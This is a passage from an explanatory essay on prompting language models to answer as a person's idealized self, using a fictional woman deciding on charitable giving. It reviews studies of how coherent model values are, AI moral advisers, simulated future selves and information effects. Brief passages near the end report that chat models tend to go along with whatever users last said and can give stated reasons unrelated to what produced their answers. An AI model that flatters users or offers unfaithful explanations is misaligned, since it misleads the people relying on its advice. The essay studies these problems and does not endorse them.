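The comparison probably overstates how consistent the models are relative to people. Each participant gave a single answer per question, while the researchers could read the probabilities behind a model's answer. A model that moves from 55% "yes" to 45% "yes" has barely changed on this scale, but a person with the same leanings might switch answers. It can also be reasonable to answer related questions differently, since someone may think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

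Moore and colleagues also tried adding the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions that measure it. Naming an unrelated value tended to change the answers more than naming the relevant one. These are old models, but the result is a reason not to assume that the word "consistent" in a prompt will affect only consistency.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made a stronger claim, that large models have coherent values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula would match the models' choices as closely as possible:

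P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If the formula predicts choices well, the choices fit a single ranking with some noise.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a ranking of outcomes to each model's choices, and the ranking predicted those choices better for larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, and the fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. However, these preferences failed to work as incentives in tests of the models'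 behaviour.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The instructions give the example of changing a poor-quality generator into an excellent one. After people and another model checked these sets of seven, 100 sets remained.

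The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one fixed statement. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% passed. When the same models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better version 97.3% of the time. So they could tell that the excellent generator was better, but might still choose it over an unrelated outcome less often than they chose a worse one.

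Reasoning usually helped, while size did not reliably help:

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The pass rate can be both too strict and too lenient. One small dip fails a whole curve, even if the model mostly chose as it should, and by a more forgiving measure the curves were close to rising steadily. But a completely flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the improvements would get a perfect score. Ajayi and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, which may explain part of its lead. The study also reports low consistency on religion, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion.

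These two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can have few cycles in its preferences among 500 fixed outcomes and still respond erratically when one of the outcomes improves slightly. Pooling a model's answers may also make it look more orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Stober (2026) pooled a model's answers to moral trade-offs and got a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices.

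*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested directly whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. Suppose a model prefers 6% to 1% in 70% of runs, and 15% to 6% in 80%. If a single noisy ranking lay behind these choices, the model should prefer 15% to 1% in at least 80% of runs. In symbols:

P(i over k) ≥ max( P(i over j), P(j over k) ), whenever both probabilities on the right are at least ½

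Every model in the study broke this rule too often for noise to explain it. Several rankings together predicted the choices better than one ranking did. This is consistent with a model that has not settled on one character, so forty replies about Ana may come from two or three different rankings of what she cares about.

Telling a model which ethics to follow doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) had three small open-weight models answer as followers of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They varied the framing of each scenario, translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions. In the worst cases, 78% of reply pairs conflicted. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable, because the framings raised slightly different moral questions.

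### A steady answer about the wrong person

These studies mostly measure whether a model agrees with itself. Ana needs the model to be right about her, which is a different matter.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, come closest to her situation. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and had them answer on that person's behalf. The models estimated the most the person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between two. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay at most $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $350, B is the better deal by $50, so the model should also estimate that B's price could rise by $50 before the person was indifferent.

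The two kinds of answer often disagreed, and asking more times doesn't remove a disagreement between averages. A similar test for Ana would be to ask the model for a percentage in some runs and, in others, whether she would agree to 3%, 5% or 8%. If the model gives 5% when asked for a figure but answers that she would refuse 3%, no single percentage fits both answers.

Ford and colleagues are careful to say that passing their test would not show that a model had described the person accurately. The reason is a simple piece of statistics. Suppose there is a percentage a* that a consistent Ana would actually give. Then the average squared error of the model's answers A is

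E[(A − a*)²] = Var(A) + (E[A] − a*)²

The first term on the right measures how much the answers vary, and the second measures how far their average is from the truth. Suppose a* is 2%. A model whose answers average 5% with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an average squared error of 9.04, while one whose answers average 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2 has an error of 4.25. A user who saw only the answers would probably trust the first model more because its answers vary less.

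The same caution applies when models simulate real people. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and compared the simulated preferences over 150 American policies with models' own. A simulated senator's ranking of those policies can be perfectly consistent and still differ from the real senator's, though for a senator, at least, anyone can check it against the voting record.

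The baseline Ana can be too consistent, just as she can be too well informed, and the measured shift will then be too small. A writer can check this by asking the baseline Ana about the coat, her family and her donations in separate conversations. If she never contradicts herself, the model has probably made her too consistent.

### Whether consistency is worth having

The clearest argument against valuing consistency for its own sake is that people can become consistent by getting worse. If Ana became willing to let the child drown to save her coat, she would remove the conflict just as fully as if she gave 15%. Richard Brandt raised a related objection to reflective equilibrium. He argued that fitting beliefs together makes them credible only if they had some credibility to begin with, and that nobody has shown that strongly held moral judgments do. Critics say the result may be a coherent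 fiction. Someone who starts out convinced that random killing is a duty could, in principle, build a coherent moral theory around it.

Consistent preferences can be objectionable in a model too. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The calculation depends on how they fitted the curves, but it illustrates how a model can rank lives consistently yet in a way few people would defend.

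A second objection is that conflicts between a person's judgments can be informative. Ana's readiness to ruin the coat and her reluctance to give more may each reflect a real consideration, such as the child's need and her family's. If a model resolves the conflict by dropping one judgment, it also drops the consideration behind it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models' own incoherence may similarly be a faithful reproduction of real moral disagreement in their training texts.

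Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept much of this, because the wide version requires more than consistency. The random killer has to consider the arguments against killing and everything known about its victims, and explain why his theory fits the facts better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a researcher who refuses to give up creationism, who may also reach absurd results while apparently following the right procedure. The killer may still not change his mind, but on this account his starting point would be more responsible for that than the method.

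Some evidence also suggests that coherence helps models get things right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes a form of reflective equilibrium in which training makes a model's outputs fit together better, and links it to higher accuracy and truthfulness. This evidence is encouraging for questions with known answers, where errors are likely to conflict with the many true things a model has learned. It is weaker for a moral question like Ana's, because all three of her repairs fit the same facts.

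Ajayi and colleagues give trust as a more practical reason to value coherence. If a person's choice in one situation doesn't help predict her choice in the next, nobody can rely on her, however reasonable each choice is. The same applies to the model advising Ana. If it recommends 6% when she mentions the coat and 1% when she mentions her mother, she will learn to mention whichever gets the answer she wants.

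Ana may find the list of conflicts more useful than the model's resolution of them. She might never have noticed that 1% is enough only because she limits her duty to emergencies, and now she can ask whether she believes in that limit. If she doesn't, she has a reason to give more, although she still has to decide how much.

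## Being the person one wishes to be

Four of the lines in Ana's profile describe what she does, believes or would do. The fifth, "She wishes she were more generous," describes how she would like to be different. An idealized-self prompt can build on it directly:

> You are Ana, now as generous as she wishes to be. [Her five lines.] What percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

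Several different wishes fit her fifth line, and they don't all lead to the same percentage.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such wishes in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as Ana's desire to spend €150 on a new coat. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a wish to care less about coats.

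Frankfurt also separated having a desire from acting on it. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. An addict who hates his addiction, by contrast, wants his desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and thought that nobody without such volitions is fully a person.

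Ana's wish could be of either kind:

> You are Ana, and you now feel the desire to help strangers as strongly as she wishes she felt it.

> You are Ana, and your desire to help strangers now wins whenever it competes with a desire to spend money on yourself.

The first Ana feels more for strangers but might still give 1%, because her family comes first and she still distrusts charities. The second Ana will probably give more, but only from money she would have spent on herself.

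Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Ana may wish she were generous only because her sister once called her mean, and she may also wish that her sister's opinion mattered less to her. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, which ends the series of higher-order desires. Some people may do this, but Ana's profile doesn't record whether she has.

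### The self she wants and the self she owes

In 1987 the psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished two standards that people compare themselves with. The ideal self has the qualities a person hopes to have, and the ought self has the qualities she believes she has a duty to have. Either standard can be her own or one she believes someone else, such as a parent, holds for her. Higgins predicted that people who fall short of the ideal feel sad or disappointed, while those who fall short of the ought feel guilty or anxious. Later studies have found the pairing less clear-cut.

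*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on fitting models to people whose choices differ, includes one survey respondent's descriptions of who she would like to be, who she ought to be, and who she is. She would like to have more patience and self-control, and to be less selfish in her first thoughts. She thinks she ought to be more helpful and not leave the dishes to her husband, who works twelve hours a day. She describes her actual self as "so generous" and says she puts everyone else's needs first every time. A model answering as her ideal self would focus on controlling her impulses, and one answering as her ought self would focus on helping more at home, but her description of her actual self suggests little need for either change.

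For Ana, the two standards could pull in opposite directions:

> You are Ana, now the person she hopes to become. What percentage of your income should you give to charity?

> You are Ana, now the person she feels obliged to be. What percentage of your income should you give to charity?

Ana's profile supports a higher figure for the first prompt, because the only hope in it is to be more generous. "Her family comes first" reads more like an obligation, so the second prompt might produce 1% again, or less if her parents expect her to save for their care. A writer who uses the vaguer phrase "your best self" leaves the model to choose between the two meanings. He could avoid this by asking Ana both questions and pasting her answers into the prompt.

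### A model trained on one person's record

Even a careful answer from Ana includes only what she can report about herself. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes iSAGE, a language model that would be fine-tuned on much more of a person's life. The user would choose the material, which could include private reflections, social media posts, conversations about moral dilemmas and records of behavior.

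One of the system's purposes is self-knowledge. People partly learn what they value by noticing what they do, and friends sometimes notice first. People also tend to remember themselves too favorably, which a written record can correct. The system would describe what the kind of person who made Ana's choices tends to value and would probably do now, along with its confidence and the facts it relied on. If she rejected the description, she would have to work out why, which Giubilini and colleagues also count as a gain in self-knowledge.

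The other purpose is self-creation. Philosophers disagree about whether people discover a true self or make one by endorsing some of their desires over others. Giubilini and colleagues associate the second view with Frankfurt and take a middle position, that the self is stable enough to guide choices for some time but changes over longer periods. They want the system to follow these changes and perhaps forecast them, though they call the forecasting "highly speculative".

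In their example, a user named Alex cares about family and loyalty, then takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also tells her that career and success seem to have become more important to her relative to family over the past year, so she can decide whether she wants that change.

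Alex's calendar might also mean that she values her parents as much as ever but her employer takes up her evenings. A system that infers values from conduct will tend to underestimate how much she values them. From Ana's bank statements, it would infer that 1% is about what giving is worth to her, and it would treat her wish to be more generous only as a mismatch between her words and her conduct. Giubilini and colleagues want the system to show people such mismatches, but they leave the user to decide whether to change her ideals or her actions. If Alex is tired, she may conclude that she was never a family person.

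They acknowledge that an environmentalist who learns how far he falls short of his ideals might give up on the cause, and that predicting someone's character could help make the prediction come true. The proposal is theoretical, and at the time nobody had tested the abilities it relies on in the context of personal moral guidance.

### Two models and the gap between them

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) works out what such an adviser should do when the user and her record disagree. His adviser keeps one model of the user as she is now, called her digital duplicate, and another of her aspirational self. Both start from her self-reports and possibly data about her behavior, and the adviser can revise both.

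Suppose a user who wants to be a strict vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish a generous host has cooked for her. The adviser compares its model of who she is now with its model of who she wishes to be, and gives the reply most likely to narrow the gap. Its advice always leads from the present self towards the aspirational one, so it never has to side with one against the other.

Lang gives no formula, but the rule can be written as

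a* = argmaxₐ P( d(Nₐ, W) < d(N, W) )

where N is Ana now, Nₐ is Ana after following advice a, W is the Ana she wishes to be, and d is the distance between two selves. Read literally, the rule favours timid advice. Giving €5 more a month would almost certainly bring Ana slightly closer to W, while a jump to 10% might bring her much closer or put her off giving altogether. So the adviser should also weigh how far each piece of advice would move her.

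Someone must also define d. Ana may be closer to the woman she wants to be if she gives 2% gladly than if she gives 6% and resents it. Lang deals with part of this by including wishes about how the person changes in the aspirational self. His example is someone who wants to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through diet and lifestyle changes, but not in a single month by any means necessary. Similarly, Ana might want to give more without leaving her family short of money.

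Lang prefers this adviser to one with a built-in creed, such as a utilitarian or Calvinist chatbot. People have little reason to consult a chatbot whose creed they don't already hold, and its creed stays fixed when their views change. An adviser that can change faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. For example, Ana tells it in January that she wants to become someone who gives 10%. In June it suggests that she raise her giving from 2% to 4%, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be.

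The adviser could hold to what she said in January, which Lang calls dropping anchor. If her values have changed, it will keep urging her to become someone she no longer wants to be. Or it could chase the horizon, accepting whatever she says now. Her aspiration could then shrink every time giving became inconvenient, until W matched N without any increase in her giving.

### Why someone might reject the portrait

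Lang gives three explanations for Ana's reply in June. The details about Ana are invented.

| Explanation | What it would mean for Ana | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model of her is wrong | By "generous" she meant patient with her mother | Correct the portrait |
| Her values have changed | Since her mother's stroke, she thinks her spare money belongs to her family | Update the portrait |
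| Her will is weak, or she misjudges herself | She still admires people who give 10%, but she wants a new kitchen | Keep the portrait for now and question her |

If Ana is honest and knows herself well, the first two cases are easy to tell apart. In the first she will say that she never wanted to give 10%, and in the second that she no longer wants to. In the third case she says one of these things but is insincere or mistaken.

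In Lang's example, an adviser tells a utilitarian to give away a great deal of money, and the utilitarian decides that utilitarianism is too demanding. He may have discovered that he never fully believed it. Or he may have moved from "I find this intolerably costly" to "this theory asks too much" because the second thought lets him keep the money. Lang thinks an adviser should be suspicious of that step, since living up to a value often feels too hard when the time comes to act on it.

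Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will, which distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Some conflicts arise only from circumstances, as when a visitor with one day in town must choose between a mountain hike and a concert. Others are between two ways of seeing the same choice, each of which leaves out the other's reasons. When an aspiring vegetarian reflects on what to eat, the taste of meat doesn't count at all, but when she is hungry it may be the only thing that counts. Callard holds that weakness of will occurs only in the second kind of conflict. So if Ana can't decide between two good charities, the adviser needn't suspect weakness of will.

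The adviser should normally support the considered view, but Lang makes an exception for cases like Huckleberry Finn's. A wish that looks like weakness can be the start of a better value the person can't yet defend. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because he sincerely believes he is doing wrong. An adviser that always backed his considered view would have told him to turn Jim in.

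Callard also observes that people who aspire to a value act partly on reasons they don't yet understand. Someone learning to love music has to listen for a while before she hears what there is to love. Ana could therefore reject good advice because she doesn't yet know what generous people get out of giving.

### Reasoning with the user

Lang's remedy, which he calls co-reasoning, is for the adviser to question Ana rather than obey or overrule her. It tells her that her June reply doesn't fit what she said in January and asks what has changed. It might also ask how she felt when it suggested 4%, and whether she has met demands before that seemed too great. Ana can question the adviser in return, and it must explain why it doubts her.

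An aspiration she held in January presumably still holds in June unless something has happened. She needs better reasons for a sudden, large and poorly explained change than for a small one with an obvious cause. She only has to prove that her new values are hers, not that they are good. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves both models as they are and waits for more evidence.

Lang gives Ana such a large part for two main reasons. Much of her life happens where the adviser can't observe it, so the adviser depends on what she tells it. Becoming a certain kind of person is also partly her decision. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang accepts this objection to an adviser that dictates, but not to one that reasons with its user.

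Queloz's objection applies to the ordinary idealized-self prompt, which produces a decision on Ana's behalf in a single reply. A prompt closer to Lang's proposal would be:

> Here is Ana as she is now: [her five lines]. Here is the person she wishes to be, in her own words: [her description]. Suggest one step from the first towards the second. If she rejects the description, don't change it yet. Ask whether it was never accurate or has stopped being accurate, and what happened. Then let her decide what to do.

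### How well the remedy works

Lang's paper is conceptual and includes no trial with users, but we can apply his table of explanations to Ana's case. Joint reasoning works well for the first explanation. If she meant patience rather than money, a single question will probably reveal that, and the adviser can correct its portrait of her.

It does much worse at telling changed values from weakness of will. The Ana whose mother had a stroke and the Ana who wants a kitchen can both say that family has come to matter more to them, and both may believe it. Suppose that Ana would give a convincing explanation 80% of the time if her values had changed and 60% of the time if she were making an excuse. If the adviser starts out thinking the two equally likely, then after hearing a convincing explanation it should put the probability of changed values at

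0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

The percentages are invented, but the adviser learns little whenever people can produce a good excuse almost as easily as a good reason. Articulate people would pass this test more often than inarticulate ones, whatever their motives. People whose ideals changed gradually would also pass more easily than those whose ideals changed suddenly, even though people can talk themselves out of an ideal gradually.

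Lang suggests that a sense of having betrayed one's principles is evidence of weakness, while a feeling of distance from the old ideal is evidence of real change. He allows that other facts can outweigh this evidence, and he is right to be cautious. People who leave a strict religion may feel guilty for years about things they no longer think wrong, and someone who has found a good excuse for their weakness may feel only relief.

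A question about timing might work better. Weakness of will mostly affects sacrifices people have to make soon, so the adviser could ask Ana to set up a monthly transfer that starts in a year. If she readily agrees to that but refuses to start now, she probably still has the aspiration. If she refuses both, the aspiration has probably changed or was never hers.

The adviser also needs to be even-handed. If Ana announced in June that she now wanted to give 20%, the change would be as sudden as dropping to 1%, and Lang's rule would require the same questions. A writer can run both versions and compare how hard the model presses her. If it questions only the drop, it is promoting generosity rather than protecting her aspirations. The model may also accept both changes without question and go along with whatever she said last, which chat models are prone to do because people tend to give higher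 ratings to replies that agree with them.

The adviser's stated reason for doubting Ana may also not be what produced the doubt. Lang requires the adviser's explanations to be true to how the system works, and he points to early tools for inspecting the inside of models. But the experiments with edited notes showed that a model can write sensible reasons that have little to do with its answer.

A deeper worry is that the conversation may create the values it is supposed to find. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that preferences in new situations form through reflection and rarely exist beforehand. If so, Ana may have no settled view about 4% until the adviser asks, and the way it asks could influence the view she forms. Lang discusses this as interference. He expects the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated, impressionable or constantly consulting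 the adviser, and he wants the adviser to influence people as little as possible unless they choose otherwise. Advertisers, politicians and relatives already influence everyone, as Lang replies, but they don't claim to speak as Ana's better self.

Critics could also object that the adviser would help bad people become worse. Lang's example is a eugenicist who wants to live up to his beliefs. Lang answers that developers can exclude the most repugnant values, and that bad values tend not to survive honest questioning. The second answer is optimistic, since a clever eugenicist might leave the conversation with better arguments. But the adviser is meant only to predict what the user would tell herself if she were more like the person she wished to be. Lang doesn't claim that this advice is right, and it can be no better than the user's ideals.

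Joint reasoning is therefore better for settling who should decide than for finding out whether Ana has changed or weakened. She keeps control, and the adviser has a reason not to give in at once. When neither can tell which explanation is true, the portrait stays as it was. The adviser revises it only when Ana gives good enough reasons, so repeating an excuse won't change it. But she can still act on the excuse, and a convincing one may change the portrait too.

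### Conversations with a simulated older self

In a related kind of portrait, a model plays the user at an older age. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people aged 18 to 30, who described their lives and what they hoped for by age 60. GPT-3.5 turned their answers into memories for the older self, and another program aged their photographs. Participants then exchanged messages with their simulated 60-year-old self for 10 to 30 minutes.

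The final sample was 344 people, of whom 73 talked to their future selves. The others chatted with an ordinary assistant, filled in the same life questionnaire without a conversation, or only completed the surveys before and after. The main outcome was future self-continuity, meaning how connected people feel to the person they will later be. These are the average changes on seven-point scales:

| Group | Anxiety | Future self-continuity | Self-reflection | Insight |
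|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future self | −0.68 | +0.42 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Questionnaire only | −0.04 | +0.22 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Surveys only | +0.21 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Anxiety fell and continuity rose, although the difference in anxiety between the future-self and ordinary-assistant groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The questionnaire alone produced about half the gain in continuity. Self-reflection and insight, the measures closest to the self-knowledge that Giubilini and colleagues hope for, didn't differ detectably between the groups.

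Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not measure whether the portrait was accurate, and their prompt fixed some of it in advance. It introduced each person as "successful" in the career they had named and invited them to give "definitive advice and life lessons". Users reported that their future selves led different lives but seemed to have the same values and beliefs. This is unsurprising because the model built those selves from the users' present answers. People generally underestimate how much they will change, so a portrait that feels familiar may be wrong.

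In *Letters from Future Self*, Jeon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model adds anything to what people can imagine alone. They asked 36 young Koreans who were exploring careers to write a letter to themselves three years in the future. Twelve then wrote their own replies, twelve received a reply that GPT-4o wrote as their future self, and twelve chatted with it in that role. Ratings of career identity, clarity of goals and career stress improved in all three groups and were still better a week later. Participants' sense of continuity with their future selves and confidence in their own abilities also rose, but only temporarily.

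The three groups improved by similar amounts on the outcomes the exercise targeted, though people who received the model's letters were more satisfied than those who wrote their own (6.4 against 5.9 out of 7). With twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it had no group that skipped the exercise.

The sample replies in the paper also differ in tone. One participant who wrote his own reply predicted that work would be boring, that he would still stay up late, and that his plans would take another two years. The model's letter to another participant described a busy, rewarding life as a reporter and included a promise to always be there cheering her on. Two letters for different people are weak evidence, but Jeon and colleagues had instructed the model to offer realistic "positive future visions" and to guess where the profile had gaps. When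 one participant asked the chat version how long it would take to pass an exam, it predicted success within two years.

Newer experiments have used stronger models and more lifelike portrayals of the future self. In another paper titled *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 92 people talk with Claude 4 for about seven minutes. Claude played their future self in text, in a copy of their voice or as a talking avatar, or, as a control, spoke to them in a neutral voice. All three future selves raised continuity more than the control, by 0.60 to 0.76 points, with no clear difference between them. After correction for the number of comparisons, the study detected no effect on anxiety or hope. Each group had only 23 people, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result on anxiety, though it doesn't support it either.

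People who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more continuity, with a correlation of 0.39. Albrecht and colleagues take this to mean that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. Feeling close to their future selves may also have led people to rate the conversation as more persuasive.

The most informative experiment for Ana varied what the older self had done. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as medical school and law school. One group met an avatar of themselves, 30 years older, who had taken the first option, and a second group met one who had taken the other. A third group met both. A fourth met both, plus an avatar who had taken a third option that the model had invented from their goals. The control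 group thought the decision over in their usual way.

| Older selves that people met | Change of choice | With avatars | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who took A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who took B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One of each | Switched to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and the invented C | Chose a third option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The first two results fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the paper's abstract calls them significant. Each group had only 37 to 40 people, so the first row compares about seven people with three. The last two results did reach the threshold, but nobody had suggested a third option to the control group, so they were much less likely to choose it.

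If these results hold up, people tend to move towards whichever life they hear about. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed the avatars to show how each choice could turn out well, so although participants may have learned something about an option they had not fully imagined, they learned little about how it might go badly. Someone could build a contented older Ana who had given 10% all her life and another who had given 1%. If each moved Ana towards the percentage it described, neither would have shown what she wants, and her agreement with one of them would be weak evidence that it was accurate.

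### An older self and a better one

These experiments also simulate age, which is not the improvement Ana wishes for. At 60 she may have paid off her mortgage and give 10%, or she may be ill and give nothing. Thirty more years could make her more generous, more cautious or tired of being asked. The woman she wishes to be could have her present age, income and family, and differ only in how readily she gives.

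> You are Ana at 60. What percentage of your income should you have given to charity when you were younger?

> You are Ana today, but as generous as she wishes to be. What percentage of your income should you give to charity?

The first prompt requires the model to invent thirty years of events, and the answer will depend on them. If the older Ana regrets not having given more, the writer can't tell whether the regret comes from Ana's wish or from the kind of story in which old people look back. The second prompt changes only the trait that Ana mentioned.

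*AI Twin* (2026) describes clones that are closer to a better self than to an older one. They are made for people learning English, and each is presented as a "better me" who speaks the language with the confidence the learner hopes for. A teacher can judge the clone's English, and the learner knows fairly well what she is aiming for, but nobody can grade Ana's generosity in the same way. Ana could write the portrait of her generous self on her own, as Jeon's first group wrote their replies, and use the model only to question it.

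## Comparing the prompted answers with real people who learned and deliberated

Nobody can interview the Ana who has read the accounts and thought about them for a year, but political scientists have measured how real people's opinions change when they learn about an issue and discuss it. If a model's idealized answers for many people shift in similar ways, its answer for Ana deserves some trust.

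### Estimating what informed people would think

An information effect is the estimated difference between the opinions people hold and those they would hold if well informed. In 1996, Larry Bartels estimated such effects for American presidential elections. Althaus (1998) did the same in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* for policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 national election surveys.

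Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, describe the procedure. Researchers score each respondent on a short factual quiz about politics. They fit a statistical model that predicts a person's opinion from her quiz score and from characteristics such as age, income and education. Then they raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else alone, and compare the predicted opinions with the actual ones. A common form of the model is

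ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) = α + βKᵢ + γDᵢ + δKᵢDᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i holds the opinion, Kᵢ is her quiz score from 0 to 1, and Dᵢ stands for her demographic characteristics. The last term is an interaction, which allows knowledge to affect some groups more than others. The information effect is the average change in the predicted probability:

I = (1/n) Σᵢ [ p(1, Dᵢ) − p(Kᵢ, Dᵢ) ]

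Suppose researchers quiz people about charities and ask whether they ought to give at least 5% of their income. Let D be 1 for people who support a relative, as Ana may soon have to, and 0 for everyone else, and let α = −2, β = 1.5, γ = −0.3 and δ = −0.8. If people who got a fifth of the quiz right got all of it right instead, the share saying yes would rise from 10% to 17% among those who support a relative, and from 15% to 38% among the others. These are probabilities for people who resemble Ana in the characteristics the survey recorded, and we can't tell from them whether she would say yes.

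Here, "fully informed" usually means a perfect score on the quiz, and Ahlstrom-Vij (2024), in *Political Knowledge*, reports that quizzes with as few as five questions tend to work as well as longer ones. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge set a much higher standard by defining people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would know after living out the consequences of each choice (quoted in Althaus 2003, *The Impact of Information Effects*). No quiz can measure such knowledge, and Sobel doubted that anyone could have it.

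The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that the quiz questions reflect what academics and journalists think worth knowing, and that a voter could choose well without the answers. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the questions work like a medical test, which can reveal an illness without measuring its cause. Someone who knows a small party's position on voting reform probably follows politics closely and knows much else. This is a good defence of the quiz, but it means the method never specifies which facts change people's minds, so a prompt writer can't take a list of relevant facts from it.

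Most of the estimated effects of voter information on elections are small. Bartels found that Democrats did almost two percentage points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. Later researchers found average effects of 2.3 points in Canadian elections and 3.5 points in elections to the European Parliament. Opinions on policy seem to move further. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus found an average difference of 6.5 points across all the survey questions he examined. The better-informed public would be less conservative about the environment and equal rights, but more conservative about morality and the limits of government. So if a model's informed personas always move in one political direction, they don't match these estimates of informed Americans.

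The estimates can also depend heavily on the survey. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used interviews with 2,067 people after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They counted the 26% who answered all six quiz questions correctly as informed, and estimated that with a fully informed electorate, the vote to leave would have fallen from 51.9% to 41.3%, a difference of 10.6 points. Using a survey of 30,842 people and a four-question quiz, Ahlstrom-Vij estimated an effect of 4.3 points for the same referendum.

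### What else informed people have in common

The quiz score may stand in for something that the survey didn't measure. People who know a lot about charities may have learned it because they already cared about strangers, and caring may be what makes them give. Suppose that caring raises the chance of endorsing 5% by 30 points, that 60% of knowledgeable people and 20% of other people care, and that knowledge has no effect at all. The method would still find an information effect of

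0.30 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 12 percentage points

Controlling for age and income wouldn't remove these 12 points, because people of the same age and income differ in how much they care.

Researchers try to control for anything that affects both knowledge and opinion, but not for things that knowledge changes, and it isn't always clear which is which. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen think that people partly choose a party by learning what it stands for, so controlling for party loyalty would hide some of the effect of knowledge. If loyalty instead makes people follow the news, leaving it out would exaggerate the effect. They found that the vote to leave dropped by 10.6 points without controlling for party loyalty and by 9.7 points when controlling for it. This suggests that the choice made little difference, but factors the survey didn't measure could still have biased both results.

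An idealized-self prompt can cause the same confusion, because telling the model "you know the facts" may also bring in the education, income and interests that usually go with such knowledge. A survey researcher can at least list the characteristics the analysis holds fixed, but a prompt writer can only ask the model to keep to Ana's five lines.

Information effects also differ from the effects of giving people information. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen stress that their estimates don't show how to change attitudes, because people may refuse to believe facts that threaten their views. Perhaps Ana would give 5% if she knew that the mosquito-net charity wastes little, but would dismiss the charity's accounts as propaganda if someone handed them to her. A model that correctly predicts what she would give if she knew this could therefore be wrong about what she would give after reading the accounts.

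### What happens when people deliberate

A deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures what real people think before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for moderated small-group discussions. Participants question competing experts and then answer the same survey again. In the British poll that *Considered Opinions* describes, participants also questioned representatives of the three main parties.

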